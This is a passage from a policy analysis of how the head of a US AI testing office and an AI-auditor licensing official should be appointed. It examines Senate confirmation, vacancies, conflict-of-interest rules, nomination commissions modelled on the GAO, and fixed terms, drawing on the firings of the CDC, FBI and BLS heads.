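The FRONTIER Act's under secretary, who would license AI auditors, passes most of this test. The commerce secretary, a Senate-confirmed superior, could dismiss the under secretary at will. The attorney general and participating state attorneys general would enforce the penalties for breaking the bill's reporting rules, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office. The license decisions are the difficulty, because revoking an auditor's license resembles canceling a patent, and federal administrative law generally treats licensing as a form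 of adjudication. If the under secretary had the final word, an auditor that lost its license could argue that only a Senate-confirmed officer may make that decision. The power to dismiss the under secretary might not answer this argument, because a dismissal wouldn't restore the auditor's license.

Congress could avoid the problem with one sentence:

> No decision to grant, deny, suspend or revoke a license shall take effect for 30 days, during which the Secretary may reverse it.

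The Supreme Court's decision in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025) supports this approach. The case concerned a task force of volunteer experts whose ratings determine which preventive health services most insurers must cover without charge. The health secretary appoints the members, can dismiss them at will, and has at least a year to block a rating before it binds insurers. The Court held, 6–3, that the members are inferior officers, and said the secretary need not be able to force them to issue a particular rating. Congress could therefore let the commerce secretary block a license without letting the secretary order one, although an under secretary who refused a request could still lose the job.

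CAISI's director makes no binding decisions, so the secretary can almost certainly appoint the director without Senate confirmation. Confirmation is therefore a policy choice for both posts.

### What confirmation adds

A nominee must disclose their finances, answer written questions and usually appear at a public hearing. Senators could ask a future CAISI director which hazards the office would test for and when it would withhold a report. They also routinely ask nominees to promise to testify later. That promise isn't legally binding, and Congress could get much the same benefit by requiring the director to testify every year. A hearing would have brought up Collin Burns's work at Anthropic before he started, but that would more likely have ended his candidacy than saved his job.

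Confirmation also gives an official standing. Piper and Lewis (2022) argue in *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?* that a confirmed head can claim the approval of both the president and the Senate. Staff then have clearer instructions, and other agencies have more reason to cooperate. That would help CAISI, which has struggled to influence decisions elsewhere in the government.

Since September 2025 the Senate has been able to confirm groups of nominees in a single vote, so many now get less individual attention on the floor. In December 2025 it confirmed 97 people by 53 votes to 47, according to The Washington Times (2025). The Senate Majority Leader's *Senate Republicans Begin to Process Fifth En Bloc Batch of Trump Nominations* (2026) describes another group of 74, which included four under secretaries. A nominee for under secretary for AI security could easily have been included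 in such a group. Committees still examine nominees separately, so most of the value of confirmation now depends on the committees. A nominee for an AI post can expect harder questions when the president's opponents control the committee.

### Delay and acting heads

The average wait for confirmation has grown considerably since the 1980s. The table combines figures from Government Executive (2024), the Partnership for Public Service (a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce; 2024), and the Partnership's *Fewer nominees, easier confirmations*.

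| Nominees | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Reagan administration | 69 days |
| Trump's first term, first 400 days | 78 days |
| Trump's first term, all four years | 160.5 days |
| Biden administration, to late 2024 | Nearly 190 days |
| Trump's second term, first 400 days | 157 days |

The last figure covers the period to late February 2026. The Partnership calls it the longest average on record, but the Biden average is higher, so it must mean the longest at that point in a presidency. Voting on nominees in groups has saved time on the Senate floor but has not sped up the committees.

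If the president chose a nominee on the day the FRONTIER Act became law and the Senate took 157 days to confirm the nominee, the new under secretary would have 23 days left of the 180 allowed for writing regulations. Sponsors who want confirmation should start the deadline when the head takes office. They should also set a later fixed date as a backstop, because otherwise the president could postpone the rules by not nominating anyone.

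That risk is real. In the 100 days before late February 2026, Trump made only 25 nominations, less than a third of the usual number. The Partnership for Public Service's *Recent Academic Research Confirms Detrimental Effects of Leadership Vacancies* (2024) found that even in more normal times, at least 30 percent of leadership jobs in cabinet departments lack a confirmed appointee.

Under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, the top deputy normally becomes acting head when a Senate-confirmed post falls vacant. The president may instead choose a confirmed official from elsewhere in the government, or a senior employee who has worked in the agency for at least 90 days. The acting head can generally serve for 210 days, or for 300 if the vacancy arises when a new president takes office. An acting head can also stay while a nomination is pending, and a failed nomination starts another 210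 days. A president who waited almost 210 days to nominate someone, and whose nominee then took 157 days to confirm, could lawfully rely on an acting head for a year. Piper and Lewis note that some acting officials have stayed beyond the limit. Officials can also delegate most of a vacant post's duties to someone else indefinitely.

The Act applies when an official dies, resigns or is otherwise unable to serve, and lawyers disagree about whether that includes being fired. A bill should state that the deputy director takes over after a dismissal, so that a president who removes the head for an unwelcome finding can't immediately install an ally from another agency.

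Because CAISI's director does not need Senate confirmation, the Act doesn't limit how long Arvind Raman can act as director. If it did, its 210-day limit would run until mid-February 2027.

### How much do vacancies hurt?

Piper and Lewis compared vacancies during Trump's first term with ratings from a 2020 survey, in which senior federal officials scored how well their own agencies carried out their missions on a scale from 1 to 5. The 77 agencies averaged 3.92. Agencies that had gone three or four years without a confirmed head scored about half a point lower than those with steady confirmed leadership, which is a large gap on this scale.

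They suggest several reasons. Acting heads had less reason to begin long projects because they served for about 10 or 11 months on average, against 21 or 22 for confirmed heads. Career staff may hesitate to work hard on plans that the next head could drop, and outsiders may put off cooperating. An acting head of a testing body might similarly avoid a two-year effort to build better biological tests.

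This evidence is limited because only 9.1 percent of the officials completed the survey, they were grading their own agencies, and presidents may neglect agencies that already perform badly. Richardson, Piper and Lewis (2026) addressed the self-grading problem in *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance* by asking officials to rate other agencies they worked with closely. Vacancies were still associated with lower ratings. The University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government agrees that stand-ins generally hurt performance but notes that some bring needed expertise.

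Piper and Lewis's 2022 study covered only agencies whose heads need Senate confirmation. It left out agencies led by career executives, which can keep a permanent head even when the political post above is vacant. Requiring confirmation for CAISI's director could therefore create the kind of vacancy Piper and Lewis warn about. But letting the secretary appoint the director doesn't guarantee a quick appointment, as the gap of more than 14 months before Burns shows.

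### Susan Monarez and the limits of confirmation

Senate confirmation did not keep the first confirmed director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in office for long. A 2023 law required the Senate to confirm the director, and Trump chose Susan Monarez, a microbiologist, in March 2025. She took office about four months later, on July 31. The White House announced on August 27, four weeks into her tenure, that it had fired her, according to Michigan Public's *CDC director is out after less than a month* (2025), a story from the Associated Press.

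A White House spokesman said Monarez wasn't "aligned with" the president's agenda. Her lawyers said she had refused to approve unscientific directives or dismiss experts. They also argued that only the president could fire a Senate-confirmed director, according to KQED's *It's Been a Week of Chaos at the CDC* (2025). Even if they were right, that rule would protect a director from the secretary but not from the president. Senate confirmation does not limit dismissal unless Congress adds a separate rule, and in *Braidwood* the Court held that calling officials "independent" in a statute does not create such a limit.

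Confirmation did make the firing more visible. Senator Bill Cassidy, the Republican chairman of the committee that had reviewed Monarez's nomination, promised oversight, and she testified before the committee in September. But she did not get her job back. Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, became acting director, although he was neither a physician nor a scientist. In early 2026 the director of the National Institutes of Health took over as acting head while keeping his own job, much as Raman does at CAISI.

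For a director who only tests and reports, the likely benefits of Senate confirmation are small compared with the risk of a long vacancy. Confirmation could also weaken the legal case for allowing removal only for cause, because that case is strongest when the secretary appoints the director. The balance is different for an official who licenses auditors, because the Senate's questions may be the only public check before that official gains power over private companies.

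### Conflicts of interest

Many candidates will own shares in a developer, whoever makes the appointment. A federal criminal law bars officials from taking part in a specific matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, those of a spouse or minor child, or those of any company with which they are negotiating for a job. Ethics rules exempt some small holdings, such as up to $15,000 in publicly traded shares of the companies affected.

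Suppose a researcher with $5 million in Anthropic shares leaves the company to run CAISI. Recusal, which means staying out of a decision, would not solve this conflict of interest. A bad report on an OpenAI model could raise the value of Anthropic's shares, so the director might have to stay out of tests of models from both companies and most of their rivals. That would leave a deputy doing much of the job.

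The practical answer is for the researcher to sell the shares. The Office of Government Ethics can issue a certificate that lets an official defer tax on the gain if the money goes into Treasury securities or diversified funds. At a 20 percent tax rate, this would defer $1 million in tax on a $5 million gain. But shares in a private company are harder to sell, because the company may control when employees can sell and to whom. A developer that could delay the sale would have some leverage over the person testing its models. The researcher would also normally give up any unvested shares.

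Selling shares in a former employer does not end an official's loyalty to it. Ethics rules generally bar new officials for one year from matters in which a former employer is a party, unless an ethics official grants permission. For a former Anthropic employee, this would cover a test of Anthropic's model but probably not a testing standard for every developer. Congress could extend the period to two years for the head of CAISI and require the office to publish any exception.

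The rules on leaving government are weaker. Former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter they worked on, and senior ones generally may not lobby their old agency for a year. Neither rule stops a director from joining a developer the day after leaving office. A director who hopes for such a job has a reason to please every developer that might offer one. Senior bank examiners face a stricter rule, which bars them for a year from taking paid work at a bank they recently examined. Applying a similar rule to the director would remove some of the incentive to please developers, but a year is a long time away from frontier AI, and some good candidates would turn down the directorship.

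### Pay

In 2025 the official salary for an under secretary was $207,500, though Congress has for years frozen the pay of many political appointees below the official rates. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, before salaries, which is about seven times the under secretary's official salary. The comparison is rough, because the shares can fall in value and the average hides large differences between employees. Federal law also forbids companies and foundations from supplementing an official's pay for government work.

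Low pay makes the conflict problem worse, because the people who can most easily afford the job are former employees of AI developers who have grown rich from their shares. The AI Security and Innovation Act caps technical experts' pay at the vice president's official salary, which was about $290,000 in 2025. Congress should allow the director to be paid up to the same limit. This would cost very little, and it would help an academic or a government tester more than it would tempt a senior researcher at OpenAI.

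### An example qualification clause

A stricter clause than the one in the AI Security and Innovation Act might read:

> (a) The Director shall have at least three years of hands-on experience building, testing or securing machine-learning systems, in industry, government or academic research.
>
> (b) The Director shall sell any financial interest in a frontier AI developer within 90 days of taking office, and shall take no part in evaluations until the sale is complete.
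>
> (c) For two years after leaving a developer, the Director shall take no part in evaluating its models.
>
> (d) These requirements apply to an acting Director after 60 days of service.

| Candidate | Result |
|---|---|
| Recent Anthropic researcher with shares | Eligible, but must sell the shares and leave tests of Anthropic's models to a deputy for two years |
| University researcher in machine learning | Eligible |
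| Government specialist who has spent four years attacking AI systems to find flaws | Eligible |
| Researcher whose shares can't be sold within 90 days | Excluded in practice |
| Lawyer who has worked on AI policy | Excluded |
| Administrator of large science programs with no machine-learning work | Excluded |

Burns would probably have been eligible, but Elizabeth Kelly would not have been, which is a serious drawback. If Congress concludes from the o1 tests under Kelly that a lawyer can run the office well with a strong technical deputy, it could let either the director or the deputy satisfy paragraph (a). The rules on shares should apply to both the director and the deputy.

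The clause deliberately does not bar people who recently worked for a developer. A one-year ban would be simpler to enforce than recusal, but it would exclude many of the people who know the newest models, and few could easily wait a year for a government job.

### How narrow can the rules be?

Congress has long set qualifications for federal offices. The patent judges in *Arthrex*, for example, must have "competent legal knowledge and scientific ability." But in *Myers*, the Court warned that qualifications must not be so narrow that Congress is in effect choosing the officer. A clause that thousands of people could satisfy is probably constitutional, but a court could well strike down one that required a doctorate in machine learning, five years at CAISI and no industry work, because it might leave only one or two candidates.

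Presidents have objected to much looser rules. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress required the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to have experience in emergency management and at least five years of executive leadership. President George W. Bush signed the law in 2006 but complained that it ruled out many well-qualified people. Another law says that no one who has advised a foreign government in a trade dispute with the United States can become the U.S. trade representative. Justice Department lawyers concluded in 1996 that this ban was unconstitutional, and Congress has since waived it for two nominees. The Supreme Court's recent emphasis on presidential control may encourage more such objections.

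Another legal advantage of having the secretary choose CAISI's director is that Congress has more freedom to set the terms. *Perkins* held that a department head's power to appoint comes from Congress and is subject to whatever conditions Congress sets.

An administration can also avoid a qualification rule by not making a permanent appointment. FEMA had no nominee for its top job in late February 2026, and the Senate had still not voted on one in late July. Acting officials ran the agency in the meantime, and the government can argue that the qualification rule does not cover them. Paragraph (d) of the example clause would rule out that argument.

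Eligibility requirements would still be difficult to enforce. A company that lost a license could ask a court to throw out the decision because the official who made it was unqualified. But a voluntary testing office takes nothing away from anyone, so it is hard to see who could sue. If the secretary appointed an unqualified director, Congress would have to rely on hearings and its control of the budget.

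## Would a nomination commission choose better heads?

A nomination commission, a panel that recommends candidates for an office, would probably keep unqualified or openly partisan people off the shortlist for head of an AI testing body, but it could not stop a president determined to ignore it. The most relevant federal example is the commission for the comptroller general, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The three comptrollers general appointed through that process had support from both parties, but in November 2026 Republican leaders bypassed the commission.

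### How the comptroller general gets the job

The process dates from 1980 and appears in section 703 of GovInfo's *Title 31—Money and Finance*. When the post falls vacant, ten members of Congress form a commission:

- the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, who is usually the majority party's longest-serving senator
- the majority and minority leaders of both chambers
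- the chair and the senior minority member of the main government oversight committee in each chamber

The commission recommends at least three people, and the president may ask it for more names. The president then nominates someone, and the Senate votes on the nominee.

It is less clear whether the president must choose from the list. Budget Counsel's *Comptroller General* says the president selects one of the people on it. But the statute only requires the commission to "recommend" people. The original 1980 wording said the names went to the president "for consideration," and Congress dropped that phrase as surplus when it tidied up the law in 1982, apparently thinking the meaning stayed the same. Read literally, the law leaves the president free to nominate someone else. However, every earlier president to use the process chose from a list, according to *The changing of GAO's guard*,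 an article from the government watchdog group CREW.

The law sets no deadline, quorum or voting rule, and it doesn't assign anyone to call the first meeting. A party that controls both chambers gets a six-to-four majority on the commission. If each party controls one chamber, the commission splits five to five.

### Three searches and a bypass

| Vacancy began | Party split | What the commission sent | Nominee | Time to fill |
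|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 5–5 | One list of eight names | Charles Bowsher | About seven months |
| 1996 | 6–4 Republican | A separate list from each party | David Walker | Just over two years |
| 2008 | 6–4 Democratic | A separate list from each party | Gene Dodaro | About 33 months |
| December 2025 | 6–4 Republican | Disputed | Eric Ueland | Still open in early December 2026 |

The commission agreed on a single list only when neither party could outvote the other. Three completed searches are too few to prove that this balance led to agreement, but it is plausible, since a party with six votes has less need to compromise.

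The separate lists still led to nominees both parties accepted. According to Krawzak's *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (2026), President Clinton had his own list, and Walker was on all three. The next commission advertised the job on a website and interviewed about 20 candidates. FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’* puts the number at 13, perhaps because it counts a different stage of the search. The Senate confirmed Dodaro without a recorded objection.

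GAO could tolerate these delays because the president doesn't choose its acting head. When there is no deputy, the outgoing comptroller general picks an acting head from GAO's staff. Dodaro, chosen this way, ran the agency throughout the 2008 vacancy before he got the permanent job. CAISI has no such rule, so a slow commission would harm it more.

The current vacancy began when Dodaro's term ended on December 29, 2025. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican member of the commission, said at the time that choosing someone very active in politics would be a mistake (Morley, 2025, *Lawmakers Launch Bipartisan Process to Select New GAO Head*). The four Democratic members say that Republican leaders never called a meeting and that the commission interviewed nobody (Talking Points Memo, *Dems Warn Trump Is Trying To ‘Ram Through’ His Ally*). Republican Senator Lisa Murkowski also says the commission never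 met.

Then Republicans lost the midterm elections. On November 11 the Republican staff of Paul's committee asked some Democratic offices to suggest candidates by 8 a.m. the next day. On November 16 President Trump nominated Ueland, a senior official at the White House budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). GAO has found that OMB broke the law on withholding federal money 12 times under this administration, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say* (2026).

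Reports conflict on whether Trump received a list of candidates from Congress. RedState's *Schumer Melts Down After Trump Ignores Democrats, Makes Long-Awaited Move* (2026), a partisan article that cites Roll Call, reports that the commission's six Republican members sent him three names, including Ueland's. FedScoop's *White House taps Eric Ueland, deputy to Russell Vought, as GAO nominee* reported on the day of the nomination that Congress did not appear to have sent a list. If the six did send names, the White House can argue that a majority of the commission made a recommendation, and the statute does not plainly rule out that reading. That may be why Senator James Lankford, a Republican, thought the White House had followed the letter of the law but was less sure it had followed the spirit.

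Dodaro and Walker wrote that the law requires the commission to develop its list "jointly." The statute doesn't contain that word, and both men got the job after the parties had sent separate lists. Their better argument is that the earlier commissions met, interviewed people and deliberated first.

Krawzak (2026), in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*, calls it unprecedented to nominate a top OMB official, but there is a close precedent in Elmer Staats, who was deputy director of the Bureau of the Budget, OMB's forerunner, when President Johnson nominated him in 1966. Staats was chosen without a commission, served a full 15-year term and left with a good reputation, so a commission is evidently not necessary for a good choice. But Staats had spent much of his career as a civil servant, and GAO had not recently accused his office of a dozen violations of the law, as it had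 Ueland's.

Ueland's nomination cleared Paul's committee by eight votes to seven on December 1. *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026) reports that Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, is keeping him out of the group vote planned for other nominees, so Ueland would need a separate vote. Democrats take over the Senate in January and have promised to use the commission.

The Senate is the only real check on a president who bypasses the commission, so the law has little force if a majority of senators don't mind. Murkowski said she had no problem with Ueland himself but objected that Congress had "chosen to look the other way on our own law," according to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Last-Minute Scramble Sparks GOP Fury*.

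Bypassing the commission can also damage an office whose staff keep doing good work. In a letter to the committee, 540 former GAO employees warned that "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss" if one party sees GAO's leadership as partisan (FedScoop, *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*). CAISI's test results would be at least as easy to dismiss if its head were seen that way.

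An office's power affects how hard people fight over who leads it. GAO can sue the administration over withheld money, and *Reforming GAO for the Twenty-First Century* (2026) proposes removing that power to keep the agency out of partisan disputes. A nomination commission would therefore probably work better for an office that only tests models than for one that licenses them.

### Panels that do more than advise

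Congress has already taken one appointment away from the president, that of the Architect of the Capitol, who manages the Capitol's buildings and grounds. Under a 2023 law, a commission of 12 members of Congress appoints the Architect by majority vote, without Senate confirmation. Each party always has six seats, so a candidate needs at least one vote from each party. The commission chose Thomas Austin in 2024, within about six months of the law's passage.

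R Street Institute's *It's Time to Reform the Appointment Process* recommends the same approach for GAO, because a president shouldn't choose the person who audits the administration. It also predicts shorter vacancies, but that is less certain because much of the delay in 1996 and 2008 came from the congressional commission.

H.R. 6517, which Representative Ed Case introduced in December 2025, would have a commission recommend one person as comptroller general. Congress would then make the appointment by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the president does not sign. An unofficial summary on congress.wiki shows no progress on the bill since Case introduced it. The bill's main weakness is that the post could stay empty for as long as the two chambers disagreed.

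Missouri has used a more expert commission to nominate its senior judges since 1940. The members are a judge, three lawyers elected by other lawyers, and three members of the public appointed by the governor. The commission sends the governor three names and makes the choice itself if the governor doesn't pick one within 60 days. Critics object that lawyers have too much say over the judges who will hear their cases. AI developers would have a similar conflict of interest if they sat on a commission that nominated CAISI's head.

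Some evidence suggests that nomination commissions choose well. Ash and MacLeod (2021), in *Reducing Partisanship in Judicial Elections Can Improve Judge Quality*, studied state supreme court judges from 1947 to 1994. Later courts cited the opinions of judges selected through a merit commission or a nonpartisan election more often than those of judges selected through a partisan election. Citations are a reasonable though imperfect measure of quality. But the study compared commissions with partisan elections, whereas the commerce secretary would otherwise choose CAISI's head.

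### What the Constitution allows

Congress can't simply copy these stronger panels for an executive agency. The Constitution says the president "shall nominate" principal officers, and in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803) the Supreme Court described nomination as "completely voluntary." Congress can set qualifications for an office, but a binding list of three names comes close to choosing the officer, so a list for a principal officer can probably only be advisory.

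In Missouri, the commission chooses if the governor is too slow. That wouldn't work for a federal appointment, even of an inferior officer, because a commission is not a court or a department head.

Congress has more freedom if the commerce secretary appoints CAISI's director, because under *Perkins* it can attach conditions to the secretary's choice. For about a century, managers filling many federal civil service jobs generally had to choose from the three highest-ranked candidates. That is only a partial precedent, because few of those jobs carried enough authority to make their holders officers under the Constitution. Still, a law requiring the secretary to choose from a list would have a fair chance of surviving in court.

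### A commission for CAISI

The commission could have seven members. The Speaker, the House minority leader, and the Senate majority and minority leaders would each name one member, so each party would always have two seats. The presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the National Academy of Engineering would jointly name three technical members: a specialist in AI evaluation, one in cybersecurity, and one in biological or chemical risks.

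The congressional leaders should choose people from outside Congress. In 1993 a federal appeals court held that two officers of Congress could not sit on the Federal Election Commission, even as nonvoting members. A court may treat an advisory panel differently, but there is little reason to take the risk.

No member could have taken pay, shares, research grants or free computing time from a frontier AI developer in the previous three years, and no member could take any for a year after leaving the commission. This is stricter than the example rule for the director because commission members need to recognize good testing work but don't need inside knowledge of the newest models. The ban on grants would exclude many university researchers in machine learning, but the commission would have only three technical seats to fill.

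Members would serve four-year terms and be in place before a vacancy occurs. They would vote yes or no on each candidate, and anyone with five yes votes would go on the list.

| Days after the vacancy | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 | The commission meets automatically, with a quorum of four |
| 60 | It publishes a list of at least three names, with the votes and its reasons. If too few candidates have five votes, the threshold falls to four and two names are enough |
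| 90 | The secretary appoints someone from the list or asks once for more names, giving public reasons |
| 120 | The secretary appoints someone from the original list or the additions |

CAISI's most senior career scientist would act as director in the meantime. Without that rule, the secretary could avoid the list by relying on an acting head.

The commission should also publish its selection criteria before it knows who will apply. America Labs' *Principles for Evaluating Nominees for Comptroller General of the United States* (2026) is one model. Eight groups, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Project On Government Oversight, endorsed its nine criteria more than eight months before Ueland's nomination. One criterion is a record of independent judgment. For CAISI, the commission could ask each candidate for an example of a result they reported against the wishes of an employer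 or funder. That is probably a better test of independence than whether they have ever worked in the industry.

### How the commission could fail

If the two members named by Republican leaders voted against every candidate, hoping to leave the choice to a Republican administration, the other five could still produce a list. After 60 days, four of them would be enough. The commission would deadlock only if members from both parties rejected everyone the technical members supported. The career scientist would then remain in charge while the commission kept looking, so neither party would gain control by refusing to agree.

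A party would also struggle to force a loyalist onto the list. Its two members would need the votes of all three technical members at first, and of two after the threshold fell. This could give the technical members too much influence. If the academies named three professors with similar views, the list might favor academics over people with experience in security agencies, which is one reason to reserve seats for different specialties.

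Industry influence would be harder to keep out. Developers could lobby the congressional leaders who name four of the commission's members, and any good list of candidates would include people who had worked for developers. Publishing each candidate's financial ties would at least let outsiders judge the list. It would also have prevented a surprise like the one over Collin Burns's work at Anthropic.

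The secretary might still appoint someone not on the list. This would be illegal but, as with an eligibility rule, perhaps nobody could sue over it. Congress could therefore forbid using federal money to pay a director from outside the list. For a licensing body whose head the president nominates, the law could only require the president to publish an explanation for going outside the list, and the Senate would have to reject the nominee. The Ueland nomination suggests that senators from the president's party may not be willing to do so.

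A commission would also make it less useful to fire a director. The secretary could still dismiss the director at will, so the plan doesn't depend on whether courts uphold a for-cause rule. But the replacement would have to come from a new list, and the White House could not be sure of getting someone friendlier. If this plan had applied when Burns left, the career scientist would have run CAISI for two to four months before Chris Fall or anyone else could take over. That delay would be a drawback whenever a director left for an innocent reason.

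## What does a fixed term achieve?

A fixed term sets how long the head is expected to serve and makes an early dismissal easier to notice, but it doesn't prevent one. Only a for-cause rule can do that, and after the Supreme Court's 2026 decisions, the courts may not uphold one. Several federal offices have fixed terms without a for-cause rule, including the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the administrator of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the commissioner of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the commissioner of labor statistics. Between January and August 2025, the heads of all four left before their terms ended.

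### What a term can and can't do

A fixed term most reliably affects planning. A director with six years ahead can begin a long project, and a developer who dislikes the director can't count on a replacement within months. A Commerce official could describe Chris Fall's short stay at CAISI as temporary because no law set how long he should serve.

A fixed term also means that a president who dismisses someone early has to explain why. How much this hurts the president depends on who objects. In May 2017 President Trump fired FBI Director James Comey less than four years into a ten-year term, while the FBI was investigating links between Trump's campaign and Russia. Eight days later the Justice Department appointed a special counsel, whose investigation lasted nearly two years. That was a serious consequence for Trump, but it had more to do with the Russia investigation than with the unexpired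 term, and Comey did not get his job back.

In *Parsons v. United States* (1897), the Supreme Court held that a four-year term for federal prosecutors limited how long they could serve but did not stop the president from removing them sooner. The law on the labor statistics commissioner explicitly allows early removal, setting a term of "four years, unless sooner removed" (U.S. Code, *Commissioner; appointment and tenure of office; compensation*). It lists no permitted or forbidden reasons for removal, as Government Executive (2025) pointed out.

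Even specialists can wrongly assume that a fixed term protects an official from being fired. After Trump fired the commissioner of labor statistics in August 2025, the Association of Public Data Users (APDU, 2025) claimed that "under the law" disliking the data was not a qualifying reason to remove her, but there is no such law.

### Terms on paper and in practice

The table compares the four offices, covering FBI directors since 1973, FAA administrators appointed since Congress created their fixed term in 1994, IRS commissioners since 1997, and labor statistics commissioners since 1993.

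| Office | Term | Dismissal | Second term | Heads who had left by August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI director | 10 years | No limit in law | Not allowed | One of seven served at least ten years |
| FAA administrator | 5 years | No limit stated | No rule stated | Three of six served all five years |
| IRS commissioner | 5 years, on fixed dates | At will, by law | Allowed | Four of seven stayed until their term expired |
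| Labor statistics commissioner | 4 years | No limit stated | No rule stated | Five of six served at least four years |

Congress gave the FBI director a ten-year term in 1976, a few years after J. Edgar Hoover died in his 48th year as director. Lawfare's *Why Did Congress Set a Ten Year Term for the FBI Director* (2024) concludes from the legislative history that Congress wanted to limit both the director's power and the president's influence over investigations. The term has limited directors well, since only Robert Mueller stayed longer than ten years and he needed a special law to do so. It has done less to keep them in office, and the seven directors served about seven years on average. President Clinton removed William Sessions in 1993 after a Justice Department report on his conduct, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FBI Director* (2014). Some members of Congress questioned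 the decision, but the Senate confirmed his successor within three weeks.

The IRS and the FAA provide better evidence that a fixed term can work without legal protection against removal. The president can remove the IRS commissioner at will under 26 U.S.C. § 7803, yet Barack Obama kept George W. Bush's commissioner until the term expired, Donald Trump kept Obama's, and Joe Biden kept Trump's. The FAA administrator has a five-year term under 49 U.S.C. § 106, and two administrators finished theirs under a president from the other party.

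That custom broke down in the winter of 2024–25. Trump, then president-elect, named replacements for FBI Director Christopher Wray and IRS Commissioner Danny Werfel when each had more than two and a half years left in their terms. Both had resigned by inauguration day, as had the FAA administrator, Mike Whitaker, after only 15 months in the job. Trump did not have to dismiss any of them, so there was no firing for Congress to investigate. The next IRS commissioner, Billy Long, lasted less than two months.

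### The firing of Erika McEntarfer

The commissioner of labor statistics is the closest comparison to the head of CAISI, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also produces measurements that can embarrass a president. BLS is best known for its monthly jobs report, based on surveys of employers and households.

Erika McEntarfer, a career government economist, became commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) in January 2024. The Senate had confirmed her by 86 votes to 8. *Erika McEntarfer, the BLS head fired by Trump, got bipartisan support* (Hussein and Olson, 2025) reports that JD Vance and Marco Rubio both voted for her. Her term would have run until January 2028.

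On August 1, 2025, the BLS reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000, from 144,000 to 19,000 for May and from 147,000 to 14,000 for June. (The Associated Press' *Trump fires Bureau of Labor Statistics commissioner after dismal employment report* (2025) gives May's earlier estimate as 125,000, which is the size of the cut.) The BLS routinely revises its estimates as more employers answer the survey, but these revisions were large by historical standards, according to CBS News' *Trump nominates government economist to lead Bureau of Labor Statistics*.

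Hours later, Trump announced on social media that he had ordered his team to fire her. McEntarfer first heard about it from a reporter, and the official notice was a short email from the White House, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former BLS Chief Recounts Shock of Getting Fired Over Jobs Data* (2025). Trump called the figures "rigged" and accused her of helping Kamala Harris before the 2024 election, according to The Washington Times (2025). He offered no evidence. The second accusation is hard to believe because the BLS announced in August 2024, less than three months before the election, that job growth over the previous year was about 818,000 lower than it had estimated.

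Trump's complaint about the size of the revisions was more reasonable. Businesses and the Federal Reserve act on the first estimates, so a president can fairly ask for better ones. But dismissing the commissioner does not make employers answer the survey sooner.

Statisticians objected almost at once, but their objections did not get McEntarfer her job back. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed as commissioner in his first term, called the firing "totally groundless" and a "dangerous precedent," according to The Hill's *Statisticians blast Trump over BLS firing*. Beach and Erica Groshen, an Obama appointee, help lead Friends of BLS, which asked Congress to investigate, according to FedScoop's *Statistics, public data leaders condemn Trump’s order to fire BLS commissioner*. AAPOR (2025), an association of survey researchers, explained that corrections are a normal part of measurement. ISI,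 the international statisticians' body, suggested in its *Statement about dismissal of Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) Commissioner Erika McEntarfer* (2025) that the motive might violate United Nations principles on official statistics.

William Wiatrowski, her longtime deputy, took over as acting commissioner. The next jobs report was also weak, showing only 22,000 new jobs in August, according to Mediaite's *Just 22,000 Jobs in August* (2025). Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and a critic of the BLS, to succeed her. The White House withdrew his nomination in September because some Republicans opposed him. Trump then chose Brett Matsumoto, a BLS economist since 2015, and the Senate confirmed him and dozens of other nominees in a single 51–47 vote.

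*Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) reports no evidence of manipulation since McEntarfer was fired. On the morning of Matsumoto's confirmation in August 2026, the BLS published its largest downward revisions since the ones that led to her firing. Groshen had predicted that rigging the numbers would be hard because "you would have to break many current processes," according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Labor statistics agency aims to calm furor after Trump fires commissioner*. Another former commissioner, Katharine Abraham, was more worried that employers and households who distrusted the agency would stop answering its voluntary surveys.

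The BLS did get weaker in other ways. More than a third of its senior posts were empty at the start of 2026. *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* (Heckman, 2026) reports that experts expect the lost expertise to take time to replace. The BLS also reduced the sample of prices behind its main inflation index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. A 43-day government shutdown left it without an unemployment rate for October 2025, the first such gap in its history. But these problems came mainly from tight budgets, staff departures and the shutdown, so they are not good evidence that the firing damaged the data.

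Public objections did not save McEntarfer's job, but they probably helped to produce a less partisan successor. CAISI could not rely on the same outcome. Smith reports in *Donald Trump nominates BLS economist Brett Matsumoto to head agency* that the BLS commissioner is the only political appointee in an agency of about 2,000 people. Its staff use decades-old methods and work to a monthly deadline. CAISI's head has far more say over which tests to run, and few outsiders would notice if a report never appeared.

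### How many inaugurations would a term cross?

Supporters of long terms hope that a head will serve under more than one president. A five-year term always includes one inauguration, and it includes a second only if it begins in the last year before an inauguration. A six-year term includes two if it begins in the last two years before one. If start dates fall evenly across the four-year presidential cycle, a quarter of five-year terms and half of six-year terms will include two inaugurations.

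| Term | Inaugurations crossed | Average | Chance that a president fills the post in a given four-year term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Always one | 1 | 100% |
| 5 years | One (75%) or two (25%) | 1.25 | 80% |
| 6 years | One (50%) or two (50%) | 1.5 | 67% |
| 10 years | Two (50%) or three (50%) | 2.5 | 40% |

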